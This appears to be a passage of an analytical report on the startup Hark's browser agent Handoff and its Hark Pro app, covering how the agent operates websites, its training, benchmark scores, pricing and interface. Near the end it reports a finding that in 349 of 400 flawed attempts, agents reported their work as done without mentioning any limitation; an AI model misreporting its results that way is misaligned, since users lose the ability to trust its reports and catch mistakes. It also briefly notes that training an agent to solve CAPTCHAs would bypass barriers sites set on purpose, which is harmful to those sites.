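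In early December, Stock Analysis' *Hark Stock* still listed the May round as Hark's latest and gave no revenue figure. It calls the company "pre-revenue," but that description seems to predate Hark Pro's paid tiers, which may have brought in some money since October.

The same page lists a price of $43.46 a share from Clarity, a marketplace where wealthy investors trade shares in private companies. That is 15% above the Series A price and would value Hark at about $6.9 billion if it applied to every share. The price is weak evidence of Hark's value because a few small trades can change it a lot. The lowest price of the past year was $25, about a third less than the Series A investors paid.

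## August 2026: how the Handoff browser agent works

Hark showed its first product, the browser agent Handoff, on 5 August 2026, eleven weeks after it announced the funding round. Its press release listed tasks for Handoff such as ordering dinner on DoorDash, comparing and booking flights on United, Delta and American, and finding and messaging job candidates on LinkedIn. Hark also called Handoff the best web-browsing agent in the world, based on one benchmark score.

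In *Hark previews its browser use agent for completing tasks*, Mehta compared Handoff to "tons of browser-based agents released before." Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all work on these agents, as do smaller startups such as Browser Use and Strawberry.

### Why Hark began with the browser

Adcock reasoned that "you'd never hire an assistant who couldn't use a computer," and that most computer use happens on the web. Hark puts the share at 74.9%, based on its own research. It did not explain in the press release whose computers it had studied, or whether it had counted time, clicks or tasks. The figure is plausible for office workers who keep their email, documents and calendar in browser tabs, but less so for people who edit video. It is also a poor measure of how much work an agent could take over, because people also use browsers to watch films and read the news, which they don't want to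 delegate.

The lack of APIs is a better reason for Handoff to use a browser. If a restaurant site has an API, an assistant can send it one message with the date, time and number of guests and get a confirmation back, which is faster and more reliable than clicking through pages. But few websites have an API that anyone can use, according to the account of Hark's research in VentureBeat's *AI startup Hark unveils first product*. Hark named Target, Walmart, OpenTable and LinkedIn as sites that have no official API and that Handoff can navigate easily. Hark's claim about APIs is slightly too strong, since LinkedIn has one for approved partners, but a startup cannot simply sign up and start messaging people through it.

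Even where APIs exist, a developer has to connect to each one separately. In principle, an agent that can use a browser needs only that one general skill, and Hark says Handoff can work out how to use websites it has never encountered. The browser also lets Hark avoid some of Apple's limits on iPhone apps, because it runs on Hark's own computers, where Hark has full control over it.

### Booking a table, step by step

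Suppose a user asks Handoff to book a quiet restaurant on OpenTable for two at about 7:30 on Friday. Hark first starts a virtual computer, which is software in a data center that behaves like a separate PC. It has its own browser and file system, so the agent can download and keep files such as receipts.

After the browser opens OpenTable, Hark's software gives the model the user's request, an image of the current page, and the page's structure, which is a list of its parts that the browser builds from the site's code. The list might include a menu labelled "Party size," currently set to 2, and a button labelled "Find a table." The model uses the request, image, and list to determine whether to click or type, and where.

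The model might first click the date menu, which opens a calendar. It then gets the changed page, picks Friday, sets the time and starts the search. It scrolls through the results, opens a few restaurants and checks their reviews for complaints about noise. Even a simple booking can easily take 15 or 20 rounds.

The model also needs some record of the earlier rounds. Without one, it might return to the list of results and open a restaurant it had already rejected as too loud. Hark has not published how much history Handoff keeps. *OpenCUA* (2025), an openly published method for training computer-use agents, reports that agents do better with several past screenshots than with only the latest.

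Deciding what the user would accept can be harder for the agent than operating a website. If the restaurant has tables at 7:15 and 8:00 but not 7:30, the agent can probably take the earlier one for a user who asked for "about 7:30," but it should check first if the user asked for exactly 7:30. Adcock demonstrated a similar problem in a video when he asked for a bouquet of particular flowers plus "some of the florist's choice." But Mehta points out that the video showed only part of the process, so it is hard to tell how well Handoff handled the request.

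The loop ends when the agent reaches a confirmation page or needs the user. In a demonstration for Wong in October, Handoff spent several minutes ordering a Filet-O-Fish through DoorDash and then left Chowdhury to confirm the payment. Stopping there is sensible because the user can still abandon the order without paying.

Because the browser runs in a data center, the user can do something else while the agent works. Hark can also open several browsers at once, which Chowdhury said would help with a task such as comparing local dentists. Hark kept this design for its Mac app, which Vargas describes as working through a cloud computer. Google's assistant instead works in Chrome with the accounts the user has already logged in to, according to *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities* (Bonk, 2026).

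### Images and page structure

Other developers have used images, page structure or both. In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could move a cursor, click and type. OpenAI now offers developers two sets of tools to choose from, one based on screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and another that reads a page's text and operates its controls directly.

Images work for anything a person can see, including a seating plan that a site draws as a picture. But the model has to place each click accurately. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that if clicks miss, "nothing downstream works."

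Some clicks miss because the software doesn't convert positions in a shrunken screenshot back to positions on the full-size screen. Suppose a screen is 2,560 pixels wide and the software shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 before the model processes it. A button 400 pixels from the left of the small image is 800 pixels from the left of the real screen, so the software must double the number to click the button. Anthropic advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves before sending them, and considers this the most effective single improvement they can make.

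Page structure avoids this problem, because the software can press "Find a table" by its entry in the list, wherever the button is on the screen. However, the list can be very long and is sometimes misleading. A site's code may contain buttons that are hidden from visitors or have no label, and a cookie notice may cover the button that the agent wants to press. An agent that gets both forms can find the notice in the image and the exact button in the list, but it has more material to process in every round. Hark has not explained how Handoff combines the two.

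### Does Handoff predict actions instead of tokens?

Hark says that large language models predict the next token, a small unit of text, while its own model can predict the next action, such as a click or a keystroke at a particular place. Hark's model is probably not a new kind of model, even though this description makes it sound like one.

Most published computer-use agents already predict actions by predicting tokens. The model outputs a short command such as "click 400 310," and software then carries it out. If the model gives "click" a probability of 0.9, then "400" 0.8 and then "310" 0.9, the probability of the whole action is the product of the three, about 0.65. A model that predicts these tokens well therefore predicts the action well.

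Developers could instead add a separate output to the model that produces the action type and position at once, as numbers. This might be faster than writing a command token by token. Ordinary token training treats "401" as just as wrong as "900" when the example says "400," although a click at 401 would almost certainly hit the same button. A model that produces positions as numbers can be penalized less for a small miss. Reinforcement learning reduces this advantage because it rewards any click that completes the task.

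Hark's announcement contains no evidence that Handoff has such an output. Hark advertises a price per token, which suggests a fairly conventional model. The claim most likely means that Hark trained the model specifically to choose actions. That would set Handoff apart from a basic chatbot, but not from the agents of Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft.

Researchers also use "next action prediction" for the more ambitious task of predicting what a person will do next from a record of their screen. An assistant that could do this might prepare a task before its user asked, which is close to what Hark promised in March. But Hark's description of Handoff refers to clicks made by the agent, not the user.

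### Learning from examples

Hark told TechCrunch that the August version of Handoff used a post-trained model. Hark has not described its training data, but other developers have published enough about theirs to show what this kind of training usually involves.

The first difficulty is finding examples for the agent to imitate. The web has plenty of text but few records of people using websites click by click. Microsoft's *Fara-7B*, which describes a small computer-use model, calls the lack of such data a key bottleneck. Microsoft had several AI agents generate the data instead.

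Microsoft trained the later Fara1.5 on about two million samples. Records of tasks on websites made up 60%, and 12.8% came from synthetic environments built for practice. Form filling and exchanges with users accounted for 12.5%. Another 8.8% trained the model to match a description, such as "the search button," to a place on the screen. Most of the rest were questions about images. Only 0.1%, or about 2,000 samples, covered safety and following instructions.

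A model that learns by imitating only tasks that went smoothly learns little about what to do after a mistake. *OpenCUA* therefore adds a written "inner monologue" to each step, with plans, reminders and reflections on errors. In the restaurant task, such a note might read, "The calendar still shows the wrong month, so the last click must have missed. I'll try the arrow again." *OpenCUA* reports that its agents improved as they were trained on more of this data.

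Training data can make a big difference even when agents start from the same model. Microsoft built Fara-7B on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared it with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another agent built on that model. Fara-7B averaged about 16 steps per task, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B about 41. At 98% accuracy per step, as in the earlier 30-step example, a 16-step task would succeed about 72% of the time and a 41-step task about 44%.

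### Learning from rewards

Once a model can complete some tasks, reinforcement learning can make it more reliable. One common method compares several attempts at the same task. For example, suppose the model tries a booking eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training strengthens the actions in above-average attempts and weakens those in below-average ones, with larger changes for attempts further from the average.

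If all eight attempts fail, there is no difference to learn from, so developers usually start with examples and need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Long tasks are also a problem because a single score at the end does not identify which of 30 clicks was the mistake.

An agent also needs somewhere to practise. Developers can build imitation websites for this, because booking thousands of real tables would leave restaurants holding them for guests who never come. On an imitation site, a program can check the result and reset everything for the next attempt. But the agent may learn the quirks of the imitations and do worse on real sites.

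RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) gives an idea of how much computing power this kind of training takes. The company trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with reinforcement learning on 1,200 tasks, using 144 Nvidia H200 chips for 18 days. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a hard test of long computer tasks, more than doubled, from 5.6% to 12.0%. That is still low, and these were not browser tasks.

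The run used about 62,000 chip-hours (144 × 18 × 24). Even at the late-April price of $4.95 an hour for the newer B200, that would cost about $308,000, less than 0.05% of Hark's Series A. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the work of creating the tasks. Still, a company with thousands of chips can afford to repeat this kind of training many times.

### Pre-training last

Hark is doing the stages of training in reverse. In August it had a post-trained model and planned to start pre-training later in the year. The natural step in between is mid-training, perhaps on a much larger collection of web pages and recorded tasks.

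Hark says this order lets it improve its data, training systems and techniques more quickly. That makes sense, because an experiment in post-training may take days, while a mistake in pre-training can waste weeks of work on a whole cluster. Hark can also release a product sooner, and reuse its practice websites and checking programs when it has a model of its own.

But this order means that the model in Handoff had already been pre-trained, and Hark's plans imply that someone other than Hark did it. VentureBeat noted in August that Hark had specified neither the base model nor the training data. Hark does not appear to have named the base model since.

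Handoff is most likely built on an open model. Fara-7B, Fara1.5, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and DaisyRose-27B all started from versions of Qwen, an open model. Hark also says Handoff costs less than a tenth as much per token as its rivals, which would be hard to achieve with a model rented from one of them. Hark's model may not be Qwen, since there are other good open models.

There is nothing wrong with building on an open model, but a reader could reasonably have expected models that Hark had trained from scratch. Hark had planned to start pre-training in April, and in May the announcement on Intel Capital's site said that Hark would "roll out its AI models" in the summer. Handoff is evidence that Hark can post-train an agent, a valuable skill that much smaller teams also have.

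As of early December, Hark has not announced that it has started pre-training. But it uses Nvidia's Nemotron pre-training datasets, so it may be preparing to start or running tests.

A shortage of chips would not fully explain a delay. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 30 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need 5.4 × 10^24 calculations. If Hark has 4,000 B200s, the same guess as before, and each performs about 10^15 useful calculations a second, the run would take about 16 days. Selecting the data and running smaller trials first could take much longer, and a model the size of the leading ones would need far more computing.

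Hark also has to decide whether pre-training its own model is worth it. Microsoft moved from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5 for its newer agents and says stronger base models gave it a better starting point. Hark can also switch whenever another developer releases a better open model, so a model it pre-trained itself would have to beat one it could get for free. The best argument for pre-training is probably speech, because Hark wants a model that handles sound, images and memory together in real time and may not find an open one that does this well enough. The case is much weaker for tasks like booking restaurants in a browser.

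### Websites that resist agents

Better training cannot solve every problem, because websites change and many of their owners don't want automated visitors. Older automation programs followed fixed instructions, such as pressing the third button in the second box, and broke when a site moved the button. An agent like Handoff can look for the button's label or appearance instead, so it should keep working after most redesigns. It may still fail when a site replaces a date menu with an unusual slider or covers the page with an offer halfway through an order.

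Deliberate blocking is harder to deal with. Sites look for signs of automation, such as very fast clicks or a connection from a data center, and may respond with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Handoff's virtual computer is at a disadvantage because a site may treat it as an unfamiliar device in a new location, whereas an agent in the user's own browser uses the user's connection and history.

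Some checks are designed to require a person. If a bank or shop sends a code to the user's phone, the agent has to stop and ask for it. A model that is good with images might solve many CAPTCHAs without help, but a company that trained its agent to do so would be bypassing a barrier the site put up on purpose. The site could then make the puzzles harder for everyone, including human visitors, or block Hark's computers.

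Websites have good reasons to resist bots. Automated programs copy their content, buy up tickets and test stolen cards, and even a legitimate agent ignores the advertisements that help pay for a site. Hark uses LinkedIn as an example of what Handoff can do, but LinkedIn's user agreement has long banned bots from sending messages. A recruiter who lets Handoff contact candidates there could lose their account even if the agent makes no mistakes.

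Shops and restaurants have more to gain, since an agent that places an order brings them a sale. They might give agents access through an API or a formal agreement, which would also avoid the slow process of clicking through a website. Hark would then need to persuade them to work with it, and Google can offer them far more customers.

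## How well Handoff performs in tests

Hark's main evidence that Handoff works is its score on Online-Mind2Web, a public test in which browser agents attempt 300 tasks on live websites. Handoff completed 97.7% of them, the highest score on the official leaderboard. It completed only 68.6% of the tasks on a test that Microsoft designed, finishing behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### What Online-Mind2Web tests

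Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark because they distrusted the scores that agent developers were publishing. Some developers had reported success rates near 90% on an older test, WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program the researchers wrote that only searched Google and opened a result. It completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks and 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. The best agent they tested, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the new benchmark's full set of tasks.

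The 300 tasks cover 136 websites. One is to find boys' infant pajamas for less than $40 at Macy's, and another is to work out what FedEx charges to send a 3-pound package between two zip codes. A task is rated easy if a person needs up to 5 steps to complete it, medium if they need 6 to 10, and hard if they need 11 or more.

The benchmark's tasks seem to involve few logins or purchases, and none of the 20 examples in the paper appears to need either. Müller, in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, gives a hard example in which the agent has to find, but not buy, the cheapest flight, hotel and car package for a family of three. Kohli (2026), in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, describes the tasks as extending to "checking out," but the published examples stop before that. The researchers also removed ambiguous tasks and websites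 with strong bot protection, so the benchmark leaves out many of the sites most likely to block Handoff.

Reviewers judge each attempt by checking a record of the agent's actions and screenshots to decide whether it met every requirement. The researchers also built an AI judge, WebJudge, which lists the requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and gives a verdict. Its verdicts match those of human reviewers about 85% of the time. Its rules are strict about search filters. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, the agent fails, even though everything it found would suit the user. But an agent that searches correctly and finds nothing can pass.

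The choice of judge can change a score by more than ten points. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, lists an early version of Yutori's Navigator agent at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 scored slightly higher with WebJudge than with human judges, so there is no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other.

### A lead of one task

Human reviewers at Careerflow, a company that checks data and results for AI developers, judged Handoff's attempts. Careerflow became the benchmark's official evaluator in July 2026. An agent's developer runs the 300 tasks itself and submits the recordings. Several reviewers then judge each recording independently, and a further check settles disagreements. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, the full review costs $3,500, part of which goes to the Ohio State group. Careerflow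 has a mild conflict of interest because it is paid by the companies it judges, but its verdict is still much better evidence than a score a company gives itself.

Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard still had Handoff in first place on 22 November 2026, just ahead of Navigator n1.5.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks | Successes out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.7% | 293 |
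| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 292 |

Handoff leads by a single task, so it would have tied with the other agent if the reviewers had judged one of its successes a failure. The early version of Navigator comes next in Careerflow's copy with 78.7%, or 236 successes, which is a much more meaningful gap. The copy also gives 57.3% for ACT-2, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but that is probably a mistake, because Steel.dev lists identical figures for an older system, ACT-1.

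Handoff's own score is also uncertain, because a different set of 300 similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. Treating the tasks as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99% for its true success rate. Navigator's interval is almost the same.

The percentages for each difficulty level fit a split of 83 easy, 141 medium and 76 hard tasks, slightly different from the original 83, 143 and 74. The benchmark's dataset page, *Online-Mind2Web*, lists an update to 36 tasks in November 2025, which may explain the difference. On this split, Handoff failed seven tasks, all of them medium, while Navigator failed five medium tasks and three hard ones.

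Handoff failed none of the hard tasks, which is odd because longer tasks should fail more often if errors add up with every click. Harder tasks did fail more often in 2025, when Xue and colleagues found that average success fell by about 32 points from easy to medium tasks and another 15 from medium to hard. Handoff's failures may have more to do with quirks of particular tasks than with accumulated errors. Müller, whose company Browser Use reports a score of 97% from its own AI judge, blames Browser Use's few failures on unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and pages that have changed since the researchers wrote the tasks.

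Yutori wrote in July, in *What's New* (2026), that Navigator had "effectively saturated" the benchmark. Hark announced its one-task lead a month later. If Handoff has also saturated the benchmark, the test can no longer show which of the best agents is better.

### The tests Hark ran itself

In the research preview it published with Handoff, Hark also reported results from two tests it ran itself, with an AI model as the judge.

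| Test | Handoff | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTailBench v2 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 66.9 |
| Hark's internal test | 83.2 | 75.2 | 80.5 |

Microsoft introduced WebTailBench with its Fara-7B agent to cover 11 types of task, many of them neglected in older tests. On it, Handoff scored almost four points below GPT-5.5 and about two above Opus 4.8. These gaps are small enough that the three agents can fairly be called roughly equal. On a test of 500 tasks, for example, a score near 70% would have a margin of error of about four points either way.

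The WebTailBench result is more useful than the internal one, because another company designed the test and Hark had no obvious reason to publish a second-place result. Outsiders cannot examine the tasks in the internal test, and a company's own test tends to resemble the work it trained its agent to do. Yutori also leads on its own test, Navi-Bench v2, where it reports 88.0% for Navigator n1.5, 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 75.0% for GPT-5.5.

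Handoff scored 29 points lower on WebTailBench than on Online-Mind2Web. The tasks are probably harder, but the judges and scoring rules also differ. Scores also vary widely between versions of WebTailBench. Microsoft's Fara-7B scored 38.4% on the original and 24.1% on version 1.5. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports separate process and outcome scores for version 1.5, where the newer Fara1.5-9B got 64.5% for process but 32.3% for outcome. An agent can apparently take mostly sensible steps and still fail to get users what they asked for.

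### Is Handoff the world's best?

In August, Hark called Handoff "the World's Best Web-Browsing AI Agent" and its Online-Mind2Web score the "top-ever." Handoff had the highest score on the official leaderboard, but another company had already claimed a higher one. On 5 February 2026, *Online Mind2Web* (Jain, 2026) announced that an agent called Blink had completed every task.

Careerflow also reviewed Blink's attempts, but it did so before becoming the official evaluator, and its copy of the leaderboard does not include Blink. Blink's perfect score may also combine results from more than one run. In one task, the chart Blink had to produce was just below the visible part of the page, and Careerflow reports that its reviewers marked the task for a re-run. Blink's score is therefore hard to compare with Handoff's, but it still casts doubt on the "top-ever" claim.

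Hark compared its score of 97.7% with 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 84.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). OpenAI had reported about 93% for GPT-5.4 without publishing its judge or per-task results, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from differences between the agents. GPT-5.4 was also no longer OpenAI's latest model. Hark used the newer GPT-5.5 in its other two tests, which GPT-5.5 split, winning one and losing one.

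All these models now have successors. On 8 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* reported that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The 98% is not directly comparable with Handoff's score, because this test gives partial credit and editing a spreadsheet is a different task from booking a flight. But the result suggests that general models have become very good at operating a browser since Hark made its claim.

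An agent normally appears on the leaderboard only after its developer submits it, so Handoff can stay first while stronger models remain untested. Careerflow appears to be the only outside group that has published a controlled test of Handoff. Journalists have tried the app, but a few errands are too few to tell a 90% success rate from a 98% one.

The evidence supports only the claim that Handoff was among the best browser agents in the summer of 2026, which is still impressive for a company about a year old.

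### Token prices and the cost of an errand

Hark also said it could offer Handoff at less than a tenth of the token price of comparable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is plausible if Handoff uses a fairly small model. But a user wants a finished errand, and a low token price doesn't guarantee a cheap one. If an agent simply tries again after each failure, and its attempts are independent, the average cost is:

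cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose Handoff costs $1 per million tokens and a rival costs $10. If Handoff uses 400,000 tokens to try to book a table and the rival uses 100,000, each attempt costs 40 cents with Handoff and $1 with the rival. If Handoff succeeds 70% of the time and the rival 90%, each completed booking costs an average of 57 cents with Handoff and $1.11 with the rival. Handoff is then about half the price per booking, although its price per token is 90% lower.

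Microsoft's results for the original WebTailBench show how much this matters. The last column is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

| Agent or model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | $0.07 | 38.4% | $0.18 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | $0.42 | 30.0% | $1.39 |
| Agent using GPT-5 | $0.60 | 60.4% | $0.99 |
| Agent using o3 | $0.95 | 53.0% | $1.79 |
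| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | $1.52 | 25.7% | $5.93 |

GPT-4o cost less per attempt than GPT-5 but more per success, because it failed so often. Fara-7B's result is better news for Hark because it shows that a small, specialized model can keep much of its price advantage. Fara-7B used more tokens per attempt than GPT-5 and succeeded less often, but each success cost less than a fifth as much.

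The software around a model also affects the bill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that running all of Online-Mind2Web with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $246 with one agent program, SeeAct, and $1,577 with another, Browser-Use. Browser-Use completed only slightly more of the tasks, 40.0% against 36.7%. Princeton now warns on its results page, *Online Mind2Web*, that an error doubled some of the reported costs. Even if the error doubled only Browser-Use's cost, that program still cost more than three times as much as SeeAct at the same token price.

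The significance of Hark's cost claim also depends on which rival it has in mind. In the office tests, Artificial Analysis found that an attempt cost $2.90 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.17 with GPT-6.1 Terra, although both scored 98%. An agent that cost a tenth as much as Opus would still cost more than Terra. Yutori, another small company, makes a similar claim. It describes its newer model, Navigator n2, as "an order of magnitude cheaper" than models of similar accuracy, and charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

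Hark's claim about speed is harder to check. Mehta reports that Hark described Handoff as faster than the competition, and VentureBeat reports a claim of lower latency, which usually means a shorter wait for each response. An agent with shorter waits can still take longer to finish a task if it needs more steps. For example, 40 steps at two seconds each take 80 seconds, while 16 steps at four seconds each take 64. Yutori reduced the number of steps by letting Navigator run small programs on a page as well as click, and says that some tasks that involved collecting a lot of information went from 22 steps to 5. A fair comparison would time whole errands, including those that fail.

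### What 97.7% would mean for 20 errands

A user who gives Handoff 20 errands a month would have at least one failure in about 37% of months (1 − 0.977^20), assuming each errand has a 97.7% chance of success and the outcomes are independent.

The chance of a month with no failed errands depends heavily on the success rate per errand. It falls to 36% at a 95% success rate, the low end of the range from Online-Mind2Web, and rises to 82% at 99%. At Handoff's WebTailBench score of 68.6%, about six of the 20 errands would fail in an average month.

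Real outcomes are also unlikely to be independent. Artificial Analysis found that, for four of the models it tested, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items the model got wrong on every attempt. If Handoff always succeeded on 97.7% of websites and always failed on the rest, someone who placed all 20 of a month's orders on one site would have a 97.7% chance that every order succeeds and a 2.3% chance that every order fails, even with retries.

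Handoff may do worse on real errands than on the benchmark because real errands often need a login or payment, and some sites will try to block the agent. People also give vaguer instructions than those in the benchmark. An ordinary request like "Get my sister something nice for her birthday, not too expensive" would not have passed the researchers' check for ambiguity.

On the other hand, Handoff can ask a real user what "not too expensive" means. The user may also accept a result that a strict reviewer would reject, such as good pajamas that the agent found without using the right filter. If Handoff leaves the payment to the user, as it did in Wong's demonstration, the user can spot a wrong meal before paying.

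That final check matters because agents often don't report their own mistakes. Artificial Analysis looked at 400 attempts in which an agent finished but lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. If Handoff does the same, a user may not find out that it booked the wrong Friday until they arrive at the restaurant.

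## October 2026: Hark Pro reaches the public

Hark released its assistant app, Hark Pro, on 6 October 2026 for the web, iPhone and Android, which gave the public its first chance to use Handoff. In its August press release, Hark had said that anyone would be able to try the agent later that summer, so the app came about two weeks late. A Mac version was out by 30 October, when Vargas covered it.

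Hark describes the app as an "operating system for your life," although it runs on operating systems made by Apple, Google and others.

### Prices and the free offer

Hark Pro has a free version. Wong reports that $20 a month buys twice as much use as the free version, and $100 a month buys ten times as much. A $20 subscriber is therefore paying for one extra allowance, and a $100 subscriber for nine, at about $11 each. Customers can't tell from these multiples how many errands they can hand over in a month, so they will find it hard to compare the plans with a rival's.

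Hark also offered a paid plan free to the first 100,000 people who signed up. The offer should bring in users who test the app heavily, but it makes early subscriber numbers a poor guide to how many people would pay.

The cost to Hark is mostly computing. Suppose each user requests 20 errands a month and each attempt costs Hark 40 cents, the invented figure from the earlier restaurant booking example. Then 100,000 users would cost $800,000 a month, which Hark can easily afford. Ten million users would cost $80 million a month and use up the Series A in about nine months, unless many of them subscribed or errands became much cheaper to run.

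According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, Hark's prices are the same as those of Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September. *How I'm Using AI Agents* (Caplan, 2026) compares 12 agents and gives prices for several of them, including OpenAI's Dots.

| Agent | Free version | Paid plans, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Pro | Yes | $20 or $100 |
| Muse | Yes | $20 or $100 |
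| Thine | Yes | $15 |
| Town | Yes | $49 |
| Dots | No | From $100, as part of ChatGPT Pro |

Hark Pro is much cheaper to try than Dots, but it has no price advantage over Muse, which comes from a far richer company.

### What the app looks like

The main part of Hark Pro's home screen is a box for typing requests, which Hark calls the "composer." A calming picture, such as clouds or a sunset, appears behind it and can vary by user.

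A stack of cards on the left proposes actions. Once the user connects an email account and other services, a card might show that a colleague is waiting for an approval, or offer to check in for a flight, pay for something or upload receipts to Ramp, a business expense service.

Cards are a sensible way for a proactive assistant to make suggestions without interrupting too often. A wrong suggestion at the side of the screen takes only a glance to ignore, while a wrong phone alert may interrupt a meeting. But a user who opens the app after check-in has closed will see the card too late, so urgent suggestions still need some kind of alert.

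The left side also has panels, which resemble the widgets on a phone's home screen. Hark's software selects the information they show based on what it has stored about the user's habits and tastes.

The user can type a request for anything the cards don't offer, and Handoff carries it out in the background. In *Hark Pro 亮相主打隱私保護 AI 助理可直接操作電腦*, a report from Taipei, 何 (2026) lists errands such as answering email, planning a business trip and renewing a vehicle registration, and describes a small window that shows the agent's activity. The window could help a user catch a mistake early, though someone who watches it throughout saves no time.

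The same report says the design emphasizes running the AI on the user's device. The report is probably wrong about this, because Handoff runs in a data center.

### Hark's cinema example

In Hark's most ambitious example, from its press release for the app, Hark Pro finds good cinema seats and buys the ticket, then offers to reserve a parking space at the nearest garage. Later it sends the QR code that opens the garage. Hark says the app will take each step "at just the right time."

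For a film at 7:30, the app might offer the parking space at 5:00 and send the code at 7:10, as the user reaches the garage. Sending a message at a set time is easy. Choosing the time is harder, because it depends on the length of the journey and the traffic, and a code that arrives after the driver has reached the barrier is of little use. It is harder still to work out whether the user wants to park at all, since someone who lives two streets from the cinema doesn't need a garage.

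This is Hark's own description of what the app can do, and Wong could not confirm it. Handoff was built for web errands like buying the ticket and reserving the space. The timing is the untested part, and it is also what would make Hark Pro different from an agent that waits for instructions.

### Does AI need a graphical interface?

Chowdhury compares today's chatbots to the command lines of early computers, where users had to know the right command and type it correctly. To copy a file, for example, they might type "copy report.txt backup.txt." Apple's Macintosh, released in 1984, let people choose from menus and move file icons with a mouse. Chowdhury wants Hark to make a similar change for AI and "to build the mouse" for it.

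The comparison is only partly right. A chatbot understands "make a copy of my report" in almost any wording, which removes the worst difficulty of the command line. But an empty box doesn't show what the AI can do. Someone who doesn't know that an agent can file expenses won't ask it to, and a card that offers to upload three receipts solves this. Pictures and buttons are also better for some answers. It is easier to compare six flights in a table than in a paragraph.

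A graphical interface has limits too, because no designer can make a button for every request. "Find a quiet restaurant near my sister's hotel that can handle a nut allergy" is easy to say but would take a long series of menus to specify. That may be why Hark has kept the prompt box.

After a brief demonstration from Chowdhury, Wong concluded that Hark Pro is still mostly a place to type text and get a response. Even Hark's cinema example refers to messages in "your chat." Wong also found the suggestions "nothing revolutionary" compared with those from Google, Apple and Samsung. The presentation did feel different, reminding Wong of an operating system and looking almost like Apple's work.

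Good presentation might be enough. Researchers at Xerox developed a graphical interface before Apple did, but Apple made one that many more people used. The comparison is imperfect because Apple also made the computer, whereas Hark Pro is one app among many on devices that other companies control.

Google and Apple can put their assistants closer to what the user is doing. According to Sacra, Google's Gemini Spark gives proactive briefings and can act in Gmail, Calendar and more than 40 Android apps, and Siri has system-level access across Apple's devices. Gemini had more than a billion monthly users in August. Hark's cards would need to be much more useful than what Google and Apple offer, not just better looking.

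Other companies have made nearly the opposite choice from Chowdhury's. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse's chat interface as similar to a text thread, in which users can name their agent and give it an avatar. Instinct, Poke and Slashy work inside messaging services such as iMessage or WhatsApp. Caplan likes this because users don't have to open a separate app, and compares it to messaging a colleague instead of walking to a help desk.

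Texting is probably better for a quick order, and Hark's screen for choosing among several options. Hark is betting that people will want a screen for such choices often enough to make a habit of opening its app.

### Ordering a Filet-O-Fish

Chowdhury demonstrated Handoff to Wong over a video call. The agent took several minutes to order a McDonald's Filet-O-Fish through DoorDash, then left Chowdhury to pay. Wong objected that anyone could have ordered faster in the DoorDash app. Chowdhury replied that an agent lets people decide how to spend their time. While Handoff ordered his meal, he had been able to talk to Wong and continue the demonstration.

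They were measuring different things. Suppose ordering by hand takes two minutes, while Handoff takes five but needs 40 seconds of the user's attention, 20 to type the request and 20 to check the order. The agent is three minutes slower but saves the user 80 seconds of work. If it fails one time in ten and the user then has to order by hand, the average saving falls to 68 seconds.

That is still a saving, but a small one for a user who also has to remember to return and approve the payment. The food also arrives three minutes later, which matters to a hungry user. Someone who orders the same meal every week may need only a few taps in DoorDash's own app.

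Wong accepted that an agent could be more useful for a harder task, such as finding a nearby dentist who takes the user's insurance, has good ratings and offers a particular treatment. Chowdhury said he didn't want to go through ten dentists' websites himself to find an open appointment. If each site takes four minutes, a person would need 40 minutes to check all ten, while Handoff, with ten browsers open at once, could finish in little more than four.

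The dentist search is a much better argument for Hark Pro than the sandwich, but Chowdhury only described it, and a rival may not need to visit ten websites. Sacra lists Zocdoc, which people use to book doctors and dentists, among the services connected to Gemini Spark. If one service already has the appointments and insurance details, connecting to it directly should be faster than reading each dentist's site. Handoff would have the advantage with dentists who are not on such a service.

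Rivals are also making checkout quicker. The payments company Stripe says Muse can use the payment method a US customer has saved in Link, Stripe's digital wallet, at more than a million businesses. For other shops, Link gives Muse a single-use virtual card limited to the purchase the user has approved. The user still has to approve the purchase, but the agent doesn't have to navigate a different payment form on every site.

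### The first reviews

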